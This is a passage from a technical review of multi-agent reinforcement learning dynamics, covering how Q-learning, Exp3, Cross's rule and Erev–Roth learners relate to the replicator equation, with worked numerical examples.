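Suppose a learner's score for defecting is too high by a small amount ε. Its opponent then cooperates more by 0.175ε, which raises the payoff from defecting by 4 × 0.175ε = 0.70ε. The discounted best score adds γε, because defecting has the best score, and the averaging subtracts ε. The learner defects, and so updates this score, with probability 0.773. The deviation's contribution to its own growth rate is therefore 0.773α(γ − 0.30).

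If the score for cooperating is instead too high by ε, the opponent cooperates less and the payoff from cooperating falls by 3 × 0.175ε = 0.53ε. Averaging subtracts another ε. The learner cooperates with probability 0.227, so this feedback is −0.227 × 1.53.

Deviations die out only if the sum of the two rates is negative:

0.773 (γ − 0.30) − 0.227 × 1.53 < 0.

This holds for γ below about 0.75. Stability also requires a second condition, which holds for every γ below 1. If the learners updated both scores in every round, both weights would be 1 and the sum would be γ − 1.83, which is always negative. So the oscillation needs unequal update frequencies as well as a high discount factor. The stabilising feedback works through the score for cooperating, which the learners update less than a quarter of the time.

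In the cycle Goll and colleagues describe, one learner cooperates a little less than the other and soon hardly cooperates at all. Its score for defecting adjusts quickly, while its score for cooperating lags far behind. When the lagging score catches up, this learner starts to cooperate again, and the other learner's payoffs rise. The other learner is mostly defecting, so most of the gain goes to its score for defecting, and it almost stops cooperating. The first learner's payoffs then drop, which makes it cooperate even more. The roles are now reversed and the process repeats, with each learner always adjusting to what the other did some time ago.

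Goll's master's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), finds the same kinds of instability in Q-learners that condition on the previous round and learn values for both players' moves together. This instability is a defect for a programmer who uses Q-learning to compute an equilibrium, but Goll and colleagues consider the long transients and cycles worth studying in their own right when Q-learning is used as a model of how people or animals learn.

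### Populations of Q-learners

With two learners, the model needs four scores. A large population needs a description of how the scores are spread over its members, since those with the same choice probabilities can have different scores. Hu and colleagues track the density p(S, t), the fraction of the population with scores near S at time t:

∂p/∂t = −Σ_i ∂/∂S_i [p α x_i(S) (f_i − S_i)].

The right side of the averaged-score equation, α x_i(S)(f_i − S_i), gives the velocity at which a learner with scores S moves through the space of possible scores. The density of learners at any point changes only because learners move in or out, so it follows a continuity equation. The payoffs f_i depend on how many learners take each action. If all learners start with identical scores, their scores stay identical, and the model reduces to the averaged-score equation.

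Hu and colleagues tested this model and the replicator model against simulations of 1,000 learners, averaged over 100 runs. In one game, each learner chooses between a Mac, which pays 0.5 + m when a share m of the population has one, and a Windows computer, which pays 1 − 1.5m. The Mac pays more when m exceeds 0.2. When about a quarter of the learners initially choose a Mac, the replicator model predicts that the rest will quickly switch to one. In the simulations, the share of Mac users fell for about 50 rounds before it rose, and the continuity equation reproduced this dip.

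They traced the dip to the high sensitivity, β = 3. Learners who initially had a higher score for Windows kept choosing it and rarely updated their score for the Mac. The dip disappeared with a lower β.

In a second version, the Windows payoff changes to 1.5 − m after time 10, which raises the share that the Mac needs from 0.2 to 0.5. The replicator model predicted that the population would settle on the Mac, but all 100 simulated populations settled on Windows. The replicator model updates every score at full speed, so its population can cross a threshold that the simulated learners are too slow to reach in time. Hu and colleagues found the continuity equation accurate on other games too, but they warn that it may fail for populations of a few dozen or when the starting scores do not follow a smooth distribution.

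In a network, a learner can also miss updates because a situation does not come up. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, study learners who play a separate game with each of k neighbours, where each game has several possible states. A learner keeps a score for each action in each state, and updates that score only if it takes the action and at least one of its games is in that state. If a fraction p of its games are in the state on average, the expected update is multiplied by x_i, as before, and by 1 − (1 − p)^k. With four neighbours and p = 0.1, the second factor is 0.34, so if the learner takes an action a tenth of the time in that state, it updates the action's score about once in 29 rounds.

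## Correcting for how often each action is tried

The lock-in of learners with cumulative scores and the oscillations of Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma have the same cause. A learner updates its score for action i only in the rounds when it takes that action, so the expected update contains an extra factor of x_i. The learner already computes x_i to choose an action, so it can correct for this factor without seeing any foregone payoff, though every correction has a drawback.

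### Dividing the payoff by its probability

After taking action i and receiving a payoff r, the learner can add r/x_i to the score instead of r. Action i then gains f_i/x_i on average in the rounds when the learner takes it and nothing in the others, so its expected gain per round is

x_i × (f_i/x_i) + (1 − x_i) × 0 = f_i.

A learner with full feedback would add the same amount on average. The scores therefore have mean dynamics dS_i/dt = f_i, and Boltzmann choice turns these into the replicator equation, at full speed and with no extra term. The argument also works in a game if the opponents choose their moves without knowing the learner's move in that round.

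Statisticians call this method importance weighting. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) uses it in Exp3, an algorithm for a gambler who faces several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one just played. Exp3 is the exponential-weights rule with estimated payoffs in place of observed ones.

The correction adds noise. In the running example at x_1 = 0.2, the learner records a payoff of 3 as 15 in one round out of five, on average, and records 0 for action 1 in the other rounds. The recorded payoff has the correct mean of 3, but its variance is 0.2 × 15² − 3² = 36, so its standard deviation is 6. With full feedback, the variance would be zero.

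For a fixed payoff f_i, the booked payoff has variance f_i² (1 − x_i)/x_i. This variance grows without limit as the action becomes rarer, because the square of the booked payoff grows like 1/x_i² while the chance of booking it shrinks only like x_i. At x_1 = 0.01, the learner books a payoff of 3 as 300, and the variance is 891.

The noise also depends on the size of the payoffs. Adding 100 to both payoffs leaves the mean dynamics unchanged, so this learner passes the test for replicator motion, but it raises the variance at x_1 = 0.2 from 36 to 42,436.

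With large steps, the noise can undo the correction. Suppose β = 1, rounds have length 1 and the learner starts at x_1 = 0.2. If it takes action 2 first, it credits that action with 1.25, and x_1 falls to 0.067. If it takes action 2 again, x_1 falls to 0.024. The chance that it never tries action 1 is about 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the uncorrected learner, because the division also enlarges the credits of action 2. This chance falls to about 0.11 with β = 0.1 and less than one in a billion with β = 0.01. Importance weighting therefore protects against lock-in only if the learner takes small steps or something else keeps it trying every action.

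### Exploration floors

Exp3 keeps the learner trying every action by ignoring the scores in a small share ε of rounds and picking an action uniformly at random. With n actions, each then has a probability of at least ε/n. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no booked payoff can exceed n/ε. Exp3 also sets the sensitivity to ε/n, so a single observation can multiply an action's weight by at most e. Auer and colleagues explain that without this minimum probability, the algorithm might miss an action that pays badly at first and well later.

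The floor changes what the learner does, even though the Boltzmann part of its choice still obeys the replicator equation. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the learner takes the better action at most 95 per cent of the time. In the running example, it loses at least 0.1 per round compared with always taking action 1.

A smaller ε reduces this loss but slows learning, because the sensitivity shrinks with it. For payoffs up to 3, two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound that Auer and colleagues prove is lowest when ε is about 0.028. It then limits the expected loss, compared with the best single action, to about 293. The corresponding bound for a learner with full feedback was 56.

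The ratio of the chosen-only bound to the full-feedback bound grows with the number of actions, from 5 with two actions to 37 with 100. Most of this gap would remain even with a better algorithm. Auer and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that sees only the chosen action's payoff, some payoff distributions cause a loss of order √(nT) over T rounds with n actions, while the full-feedback bound grows only like √(T ln n).

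### Dividing the learning step

Dividing the payoff doesn't work for averaged scores. If the learner moves a score by α(r/x_i − S_i) whenever it takes action i, the expected change is α(f_i − x_i S_i), and the score settles at f_i/x_i instead of f_i. The learner has to divide the whole step. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, studied a Q-learner of this kind, which changes the score of the action it took by

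(α/x_i)(r − S_i).

The expected change is α(f_i − S_i) for every action, so the mean dynamics are the replicator equation plus the forgetting term.

With a fixed α, however, the step can become too large. If α = 0.1 and x_i = 0.01, the step is 10, so a payoff of 3 would move a score from 0 to 30. Kaisers and Tuyls therefore added a cap in their frequency-adjusted Q-learning. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* gives the update as

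S_i + α min(κ/x_i, 1) (r + γ max_j S_j − S_i),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. Multiplying the step by the chance of taking the action gives the expected change:

α min(κ, x_i) (f_i + γ max_j S_j − S_i).

If every action has a probability of at least κ, all scores move at the same rate, ακ. The discounted term then adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities. If an action's probability x_i is below κ, its score moves at the slower rate αx_i. With κ = 0.01, the score of an action with probability 0.001 moves at a tenth of the intended rate, and the learner no longer follows the replicator equation with forgetting.

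Whether the cap matters depends mainly on the sensitivity, β. If two actions have scores that stay between 0 and 3, the lowest possible probability of choosing either one is 0.047 with β = 1 but only 0.00012 with β = 3. The correction is therefore weakest for highly sensitive learners, whose uncorrected behaviour also differs most from the replicator equation.

The step is never larger than α, so the formula evens out the speeds by slowing down the common actions. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the gap between a score and its payoff halves every 690 rounds for every action whose probability is at least 0.01. Plain Q-learning is that slow only for an action with a probability of 0.01. In the earlier example, where the score for action 1 was stuck at −4 after its payoff had risen to 3, the frequency-adjusted learner needs roughly 1,300 rounds to prefer action 1, while the plain one needs 330. A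 larger κ shortens the wait but caps the step at α for more actions.

Leslie and Collins avoid a permanent cap by letting α shrink over time. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the scores can move any distance, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. Steps of 1/n in round n meet both conditions. Because averaged scores stay within a limited range, every action's probability stays above some positive minimum, and α eventually becomes small enough that dividing it by any of these probabilities gives a step below 1.

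A learner can get nearly the same correction by counting how often it has taken each action. In *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, players use these counts to update their strategies. If the step is one over an action's count, the action's score is the average of all payoffs it has given. After n rounds with steady probabilities, the learner has taken action i about n x_i times, so the step is about 1/(n x_i), which already includes the division by x_i.

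### Updating in batches

Sato and Crutchfield's agents solved the problem by playing many rounds with fixed probabilities before each update. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) extended this approach to environments with several states. Its learner collects K rounds of experience, computes the average result of each action, and then updates all scores at once. As K goes to infinity, the averages become exact and every score moves in every update. In a game with one state, the resulting rule is a discrete-time version of the replicator equation with forgetting.

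In *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* (2021), Barfuss later tested how large K has to be in practice. In one task, a single learner chooses between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a collapse. After a collapse, the learner earns nothing until the environment recovers, which can happen only while the learner plays safe. The learner values the future enough that playing safe is best, but at first it plays safe only 20 per cent of the time. Two other tasks involve pairs of learners, one in a social dilemma and one in a version of Matching Pennies in which the players' roles can switch.

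| Batch size K | Single learner | Two learners in Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Doesn't learn to play safe before a collapse | Doesn't follow the predicted path |
| 500 | Learns to play safe, by a different path | Roughly follows the predicted path to the even mix |
| 2,500 | Not tested | Matches the predicted path to the even mix |
| 5,000 | Matches almost perfectly | Matches even when play cycles forever |

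A cycle needs a larger batch because small errors can accumulate along it, whereas they shrink near a stable rest point. Goll and colleagues put the required size at about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds.

The high sensitivity in these tests is part of the reason. The single learner had β = 150 and α = 0.05, so an error of 0.1 in the new estimate for one action shifts the log-odds by 0.75 in one update. The error in the average payoffs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Rare actions are even harder to estimate. If an action has a probability of 0.01, there is a 61 per cent chance that it is never tried in a batch of 50 rounds, and a batch of 5,000 contains only about 50 tries.

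Barfuss's learners made 100 updates in each run, which took about 5,000 rounds with K = 50 and about 500,000 with K = 5,000. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) reduces the number of new rounds needed by letting learners reuse remembered ones. With a memory of 5,000 rounds, 100 updates took only 5,100 rounds. The method came close to the predicted path for a single learner but not for two learners playing each other, because the remembered payoffs came from an opponent who had since changed and the learner ignored the opponent's moves. Barfuss concludes that the deterministic equation describes learners with an unlimited memory of everyone's actions. Such a memory is close to the full feedback that batching was meant to replace.

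Such averages matter even more for other equations than for the replicator equation, which is linear in the payoffs, so unbiased noise in them averages out. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an action attracts new choices in proportion to its excess payoff if that is positive, and attracts none otherwise. Suppose an action's excess payoff is −0.4, but the learner's estimate is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. The positive part of the estimate is then 0.6 half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.3 when it should be zero. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, reduce this bias by averaging each action's payoffs over the last K rounds. Their convergence proof requires K to grow while αK shrinks to zero, so that the learner's probabilities hardly change over those rounds.

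### Subtracting the average payoff

The learner can also keep the factor x_i and remove only the harm it does when payoffs are positive. To do this, the learner credits the action it took with r − f̄, the payoff minus the average payoff. It needs no foregone payoffs, because it can estimate f̄ with a running average of the payoffs it receives.

The expected credit to action i is x_i (f_i − f̄). In the running example, f̄ = 1 + 2x_1, so action 1 pays 2x_2 more than the average and action 2 pays 2x_1 less. The log-odds of action 1 then change at the rate

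β [x_1 × 2x_2 − x_2 × (−2x_1)] = 4β x_1 x_2.

This is always positive, so the mean dynamics lead to the better action from every start, but the rate shrinks towards zero as x_1 approaches 0 or 1. With β = 1, the learner takes 1.6 units of time to go from x_1 = 0.2 to 0.5, another 27 to reach 0.99, and 226 more to reach 0.999. A replicator learner goes from 0.99 to 0.999 in 1.2 units.

This learner is following the softmax policy gradient. If the score of action i rises by a small amount, x_i rises by β x_i (1 − x_i) times that amount, and every other x_j falls by β x_i x_j times that amount. The average payoff Σ_j x_j f_j therefore changes by

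β x_i (f_i − Σ_j x_j f_j) = β x_i (f_i − f̄)

times the amount. A policy-gradient learner moves each score in proportion to this slope, which is the expected credit of a learner that subtracts the average, apart from the constant β. Neural replicator dynamics, the method of Hennes and colleagues, drops the factor x_i, but for that it needs a value of f_i for every action.

A learner that sees only the chosen payoff needs a substitute for the missing f_i, and the obvious method is to divide the observed payoff by x_i. The next table compares the options at x_1 = 0.2, with β = 1 and rounds of length 1. Each entry is the change in the log-odds of action 1 in a single round.

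| Credit to the action taken | After taking action 1 | After taking action 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | +3 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| r − f̄ | +1.6 | +0.4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| r/x_i | +15 | −1.25 | 2 | 6.5 |
| (r − f̄)/x_i | +8 | +0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Full feedback (both actions credited) | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting the average without dividing by the action's probability gives the least noise of the four chosen-only rules, but the learner moves at about a third of the replicator speed. Doing both restores the full speed with less than half the noise of division alone, and an action that pays less than average no longer gains when the learner takes it. Subtracting 2.6 instead of the average would remove the noise entirely, because the change would be +2 whichever action the learner took. But 2.6 is the average of the two payoffs with the probabilities swapped (0.8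 × 3 + 0.2 × 1), so the learner would have to know both payoffs to calculate it.

### Where players who see only their own payoffs end up

These corrections do not guarantee that play converges, because the replicator equation itself can cycle. However, several proofs show that play converges in particular classes of games even when players see only their own payoffs.

Leslie and Collins prove that their Q-learners almost surely converge to a Nash distribution, which under Boltzmann choice is a logit equilibrium, in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same payoff. *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2003) presents an earlier algorithm that adjusts some quantities much faster than others and almost surely converges to a Nash distribution in partnership games with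 any number of players. In some simple games, neither this algorithm nor most other adaptive processes converge. In the 2005 paper, letting the players learn at different rates produced convergence in some games where many algorithms fail to converge.

Learning can converge without the correction. *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games* (Cominetti, Melo and Sorin, 2010) studies averaged scores without dividing by x_i, so the mean dynamics keep that factor. It shows almost sure convergence to a stationary state that is an equilibrium of a related game, and applies the result to drivers in a congested network. As with Q-learning, the factor x_i doesn't move the rest points but can change their stability. Low sensitivity makes a single rest point more likely, as in the Stag Hunt.

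*Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) studies potential games, in which a single function of everyone's choices changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches alone. Many traffic games have this property. In the paper's learning procedure, players keep scores that fade over time and converge to approximations of strict Nash equilibria, which can be made as close as desired. The result holds even when payoff observations are noisy or outdated. Players also need not update at the same time, which is an advantage over batch learning, where an opponent who updates in the middle of a batch would distort the averages.

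To reach exact equilibria, the learner's sensitivity β has to grow over time, but slowly enough that the learner keeps trying every action. In *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set*, Bravo and Faure (2013) let β grow without limit, but more slowly than any multiple of ln n, where n is the number of rounds. Suppose an action's score trails the best one by 2, so its probability is about exp(−2β). If β were ln n, the probability would be 1/n², which has a finite sum over all rounds, so the learner might stop trying the action for good. If β were a quarter of ln n, the probability would be 1/√n, and the learner would keep trying it forever.

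In one model, two players see only their own payoffs and may be unable to switch directly between certain actions. For example, a player who has just played rock may be unable to play paper in the next round. When updating an action's estimated payoff, each player divides the step by the number of times it would be expected to have taken that action so far under the current long-run probabilities, and caps the step at 1. The frequencies with which the players use their actions converge almost surely to the set of Nash equilibria in zero-sum games, in potential games, and in any game where one player has only two actions. In zero-sum games, the average payoff also converges to the value of the game.

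Bravo and Faure impose the strict limit on β because players cannot know in advance how far their starting scores are from the possible payoffs. If the starting scores lie within the range of possible payoffs, β may grow as A ln n, provided that A is below 1/(2D), where D is the most that an opponent's move can change the payoff of any one action. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1, D is 2, so A must be below 1/4. After 500,000 rounds, β would be below 3.3, and an action whose score trailed the best by 0.5 would still be about a fifth as likely to be chosen as the best one.

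## Learning rules that reach the replicator equation without foregone payoffs

Boltzmann choice supplies the factor x_i in the replicator equation. A Boltzmann learner that updates only the action it took picks up a second factor of x_i from sampling, so to follow the equation it needs foregone payoffs or a correction for missing them. Some other learning rules supply no such factor, so sampling provides the only one. A learner using one of these rules can follow the replicator equation with only the payoffs it receives and no correction.

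### Cross's rule

The simplest learner of this kind stores its choice probabilities and adjusts them directly after each round, without keeping scores. The rule is named after the economist John Cross, who wrote about it in 1973, and is a version of the learning theory that Bush and Mosteller developed in the 1950s.

Payoffs and the step size θ must lie between 0 and 1. After taking action i and receiving payoff u, the learner raises x_i by θu(1 − x_i) and reduces every other probability x_j by the fraction θu. The other probabilities add up to 1 − x_i, so their total falls by θu(1 − x_i) and all the probabilities still sum to 1.

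To find the average change in x_i, weight each possible change by its chance. With probability x_i the learner takes action i, and x_i rises by θ f_i (1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_j it takes some other action j, and x_i falls by θ f_j x_i on average. The expected change is therefore

θ x_i f_i (1 − x_i) − θ x_i Σ_{j≠i} x_j f_j = θ x_i (f_i − f̄).

This is the replicator equation with θ as the length of a round. To check it numerically, we can divide the payoffs of 3 and 1 by four, so that they fit between 0 and 1, and set θ = 1.

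| Action taken | Chance | Payoff | Change in x_1 | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | +0.60 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The expected change is +0.08. The replicator equation gives the same number, since the average payoff is 0.35 and 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.35) = 0.08. This is a quarter of the earlier rate of 0.32 because the payoffs are a quarter of their earlier size.

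Under this rule any positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely, even if the action is a poor one. The learner takes action 2 four times as often as action 1, so action 2 is reinforced more often, but a given payoff raises its probability by less because that probability is already high. If both actions paid the same u, x_1 would rise by θu x_2 with chance x_1 and fall by θu x_1 with chance x_2, and the two would cancel on average. Action 2 therefore doesn't win just by being chosen more often, as it does under chosen-only Boltzmann choice. For the same reason, adding 0.2 to both payoffs leaves the expected change in x_1 at 0.08, though it raises the standard deviation of the change from 0.26 to 0.34.

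Cross's rule is closely related to importance weighting, which divides a Boltzmann learner's payoff by the probability of the chosen action. When the step is small, adding u/x_i to the score of the chosen action raises x_i by about βx_i(1 − x_i) × u/x_i = βu(1 − x_i), which is Cross's rule with β in place of θ. For example, if x_1 = 0.2 and action 1 earns a payoff of 0.75, a step of 0.01 moves x_1 to 0.206 under both rules. The rules differ for large steps, because a Cross learner's probability can never change by more than θ in one step, while a single large u/x_i can bring an importance-weighted learner's probability close to 1.

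In place of the foregone payoffs, the learner needs to know the range of possible payoffs so that it can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, a payoff of −0.5 could lower the probability x_i from 0.1 to −0.35 when θ = 1.

Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, relate Cross's rule to gradient ascent, in which a player who knows the expected payoffs shifts its probabilities in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest. Plain gradient ascent gives every action's update the same weight. If the player instead weights each update by the action's probability, its probabilities change as a Cross learner's do in expectation. A Cross learner gets these weights without calculating them, because it raises an action's probability only when it takes that action.

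### What Börgers and Sarin proved

An expected change describes only one round. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that the whole path of the learning process approaches the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. They offered this result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

Garrido-Merchán states that the random process converges to the replicator solution over any fixed, finite stretch of rescaled time if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the step size θ shrinks to zero, and one unit of rescaled time contains 1/θ rounds. In the example with payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25, x_1 rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 in one unit, which is 100 rounds when θ = 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover an endless run at a fixed step size, where a Cross learner can settle on the worse action.

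The result holds in games as well as for a single learner, since each player's payoff already reflects what the others did. Dividing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by five gives 0.6, 0, 1 and 0.2. If both players cooperate half the time, the average payoff is 0.3 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting, so the probability of cooperating falls at a rate of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, one fifth of the 0.375 found for the original payoffs. Neither player has to know the payoff table, or that there is another player. Zhang and colleagues modelled their own algorithm on Cross's rule.

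The working-paper version by Börgers and Sarin has a wider scope. They give conditions under which the limit is the replicator equation. Where these conditions fail, they find that the replicator equation still shapes the limit, along with a second effect they call probability matching, meaning choosing an option about as often as it succeeds.

A guessing task illustrates how such an effect can arise. Suppose a lamp lights up on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and a learner guesses the side. After each round it moves its probabilities a fraction θ of the way towards the side that lit up, whether or not it guessed correctly. Let x_1 and x_2 be the probabilities of guessing left and right. Correct guesses change x_1 by 0.5θ x_1 x_2 on average, which is the replicator term for payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25. Wrong guesses add θ(0.75 x_2² − 0.25 x_1²). The total is θ(0.75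 − x_1), so the learner ends up guessing left three quarters of the time. It is then correct in 62.5 per cent of rounds, although it would be correct in 75 per cent if it always guessed left.

The wrong guesses do this because they reveal a foregone payoff. When the right-hand lamp lights up, a learner who guessed left knows that guessing the right-hand lamp would have earned the payoff. A learner who responded only to successes would follow the replicator equation.

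### Populations of Cross learners

Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, study the distribution of choice probabilities across agents who use Cross's rule. This distribution follows a continuity equation, as the Q-learners' score distribution did, but each agent's velocity is given by its own replicator equation. They recover the ordinary replicator equation as a special case.

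With two actions, the average probability of action 1 in the population changes at the rate (f_1 − f_2) times the average of x_1 x_2. Suppose the average probability is 0.5. If every agent has x_1 = 0.5, the average of x_1 x_2 is 0.25. If half the agents have x_1 = 0.1 and half have 0.9, it is 0.09, and the population responds to the same payoff difference about a third as fast. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) also finds that the average moves fastest when many agents have no strong leaning towards either action. An agent whose probability has reached 0 or 1 no longer learns.

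### Choosing in proportion to accumulated payoffs

The economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth fitted a different rule to laboratory data in the 1990s. The learner keeps a positive score S_i for each action i and adds each payoff to the score of the action that earned it. It chooses action i with probability S_i/Q, where Q is the sum of all the scores. This is the linear rule that Rustichini compared with Boltzmann choice.

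Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, models the learner's choices as draws from an urn of balls, with one colour for each action. The learner draws a ball, takes the action of that colour, puts the ball back and adds more balls of the same colour, equal in number to the payoff it earned.

Suppose the learner takes action i and earns u. Its probability of taking i goes from S_i/Q to (S_i + u)/(Q + u), which is a rise of

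[u/(Q + u)] (1 − x_i).

Every other probability shrinks by the fraction u/(Q + u). This is Cross's rule with u/(Q + u) in place of θu. When Q is large compared with the payoffs, the fraction is close to u/Q, so the expected change in x_i is close to

x_i (f_i − f̄)/Q.

The learner therefore follows the replicator equation with a step size of 1/Q. Ianni proves this for positive, bounded payoffs and any number of players, with an error that becomes negligible as the scores grow. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) derive the equation from both Cross's rule and this one. The table compares the exact expected change with the approximation for payoffs of 3 and 1 at x_1 = 0.2.

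| Scores | Q | Exact expected change in x_1 | x_1(f_1 − f̄)/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 0.0224 | 0.0320 |
| 20 and 80 | 100 | 0.00308 | 0.00320 |
| 200 and 800 | 1,000 | 0.000319 | 0.000320 |

Each payoff makes Q larger, so the learner's steps get smaller. Learning curves are therefore steep at first and then flatten, a pattern psychologists call the power law of practice. Cross's rule lacks this property because its step is constant.

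The proportional learner slows down considerably. With starting scores of 20 and 80, it needs about 127 rounds on the mean path to reach x_1 = 0.5, and about 54,000 to reach 0.99. A Cross learner with θ = 0.01 and payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25 takes about 277 rounds to reach 0.5 but only about 1,200 to reach 0.99. The benefit of the proportional learner's slowness is that it ends up taking the best action when the expected payoffs are fixed. Beggs proved this, as did Hopkins and Posch, and *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) gives a new proof.

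In a game, each player has its own total Q, which complicates the match with the two-player replicator equation. A player who earns more accumulates a larger Q and so learns more slowly, which can change the players' joint path, as unequal sensitivities can. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the ratio of the two players' totals approaches one. Ianni instead rescales all players' totals to a common value after every round, which leaves their choice probabilities unchanged.

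### Counting factors of x_i

How a learner moves depends on its choice rule and on its feedback, and each of these can contribute a factor of x_i.

Boltzmann choice contributes one factor of x_i. Chosen-only feedback contributes another, because action i is sampled with probability x_i, while full feedback contributes none. Proportional choice also contributes none, because one extra point on action i's score raises x_i by 1/Q however likely the action is, apart from the rescaling that keeps the probabilities summing to one.

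The replicator equation needs exactly one factor. There are two ways to get it.

| Choice rule | Full feedback | Chosen-only feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | One factor: β x_i (f_i − f̄), **the replicator equation** | Two factors: β x_i (x_i f_i − Σ x_j² f_j) |
| Proportional | No factor: (f_i − x_i Σ f_j)/Q | One factor: x_i (f_i − f̄)/Q, **the replicator equation** |

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, give the expected motion for chosen-only proportional learners and for Boltzmann learners who know their foregone payoffs. Their Boltzmann learners average the payoffs, which adds a forgetting term. Dridi and Lehmann (2013), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, a study of animal learning, give general equations in which the weight on foregone payoffs can range from 0 to 1. All four entries of the table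 follow from these equations.

If m is the number of factors, a single formula covers all four cases, apart from the speed:

dx_i/dt = x_i^m f_i − x_i Σ_j x_j^m f_j.

Dividing by x_i gives each action's relative growth rate. Apart from a term shared by all actions, this rate depends only on f_i when m = 1, so the best action takes over from any start. When m = 2, it depends on x_i f_i, so a common action can take over even if its payoff is lower. When m = 0, it depends on f_i/x_i, so an action grows quickly while it is rare and more slowly as it becomes common, until the probabilities are proportional to the payoffs. For payoffs of 3 and 1 and x_1 = 0.2, the right side of the formula for action 1 is 2.2 when m = 0, 0.32 when m = 1 and −0.032 when m = 2.

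In the formula, a constant c added to every payoff cancels only for m = 1. It contributes c(x_i^m − x_i Σ_j x_j^m), which is zero for m = 1 because the probabilities sum to one. For m = 0, a positive constant pushes the learner towards an even mix. If the payoffs are 103 and 101, for example, the proportional learner with full feedback takes the better action only 50.5 per cent of the time. For m = 2, a positive constant pushes the learner towards whichever action is already common.

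This works only if choice is exactly proportional to the scores. Dridi and Lehmann also consider choice in proportion to a power λ of the score. That rule contributes 1 − 1/λ factors, so chosen-only feedback brings the total to 2 − 1/λ. If the learner chooses in proportion to the squares of its scores, the total is 1.5. In the mean dynamics with payoffs of 3 and 1, it settles on the worse action if x_1 starts below 0.1. As λ grows, this threshold rises towards the Boltzmann learner's 0.25.

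### Proportional choice with foregone payoffs

Rustichini showed that the proportional learner with full feedback takes the better action only three quarters of the time, which is another case of probability matching. This learner follows the same equation as the learner in the guessing task, but at a different speed.

Even a small weight on foregone payoffs stops this learner from settling on the better action. The table gives the resting point when the learner adds a fraction w of each foregone payoff to the score of the action it did not take.

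| Weight w on foregone payoffs | Final x_1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

For a Boltzmann learner with cumulative scores, raising this weight removes the danger of lock-in.

In a game, the other players' choices affect the ratio of the payoffs. Funai gives conditions under which proportional learners who see their foregone payoffs converge to a state where every action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff. One of his examples has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating pays 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Defecting pays twice as much in both cases, so both players end up defecting two thirds of the time. They earn 2.78 each on average, compared with 2 at the Nash equilibrium, where both always defect.

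In another of Funai's examples, two players earn 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B and 1 each if they choose differently. Both settle at choosing A with probability 0.62 and earn about 1.91 on average, less than the 2 they would earn if both always chose B. If they saw only the payoffs they received, they would learn to coordinate on one action.

The state that Funai's learners reach is a Nash equilibrium only if every player chooses all of its actions equally often. Otherwise it is a quantal response equilibrium, like the logit equilibrium but with proportional choice instead of Boltzmann choice.

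### Two models of human learning

Economists have long treated the two replicator cells of the table as rival theories of how people learn. In Erev and Roth's theory, a player responds only to the rewards they receive. In stochastic fictitious play, a player tracks how often the opponent has made each move, works out what each action would earn against that record, and makes a Boltzmann choice. In a two-player game, this is the same as averaging each action's payoffs so far, both realised and foregone. After n rounds, each average moves 1/(n + 1) of the way to the new payoff, so the expected motion is the replicator equation plus the forgetting term, with a shrinking step.

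*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) compares this model with reinforcement learning that includes experimentation, in which each payoff also slightly reinforces the actions the learner did not take. The expected motion of each model is a perturbed form of the replicator equation, so in many cases their long-run behavior is the same.

The perturbation from experimentation is simple to derive for two actions. Suppose a fraction ε of each payoff goes to the score of the action that the learner did not take. The expected change in x_1 is then close to

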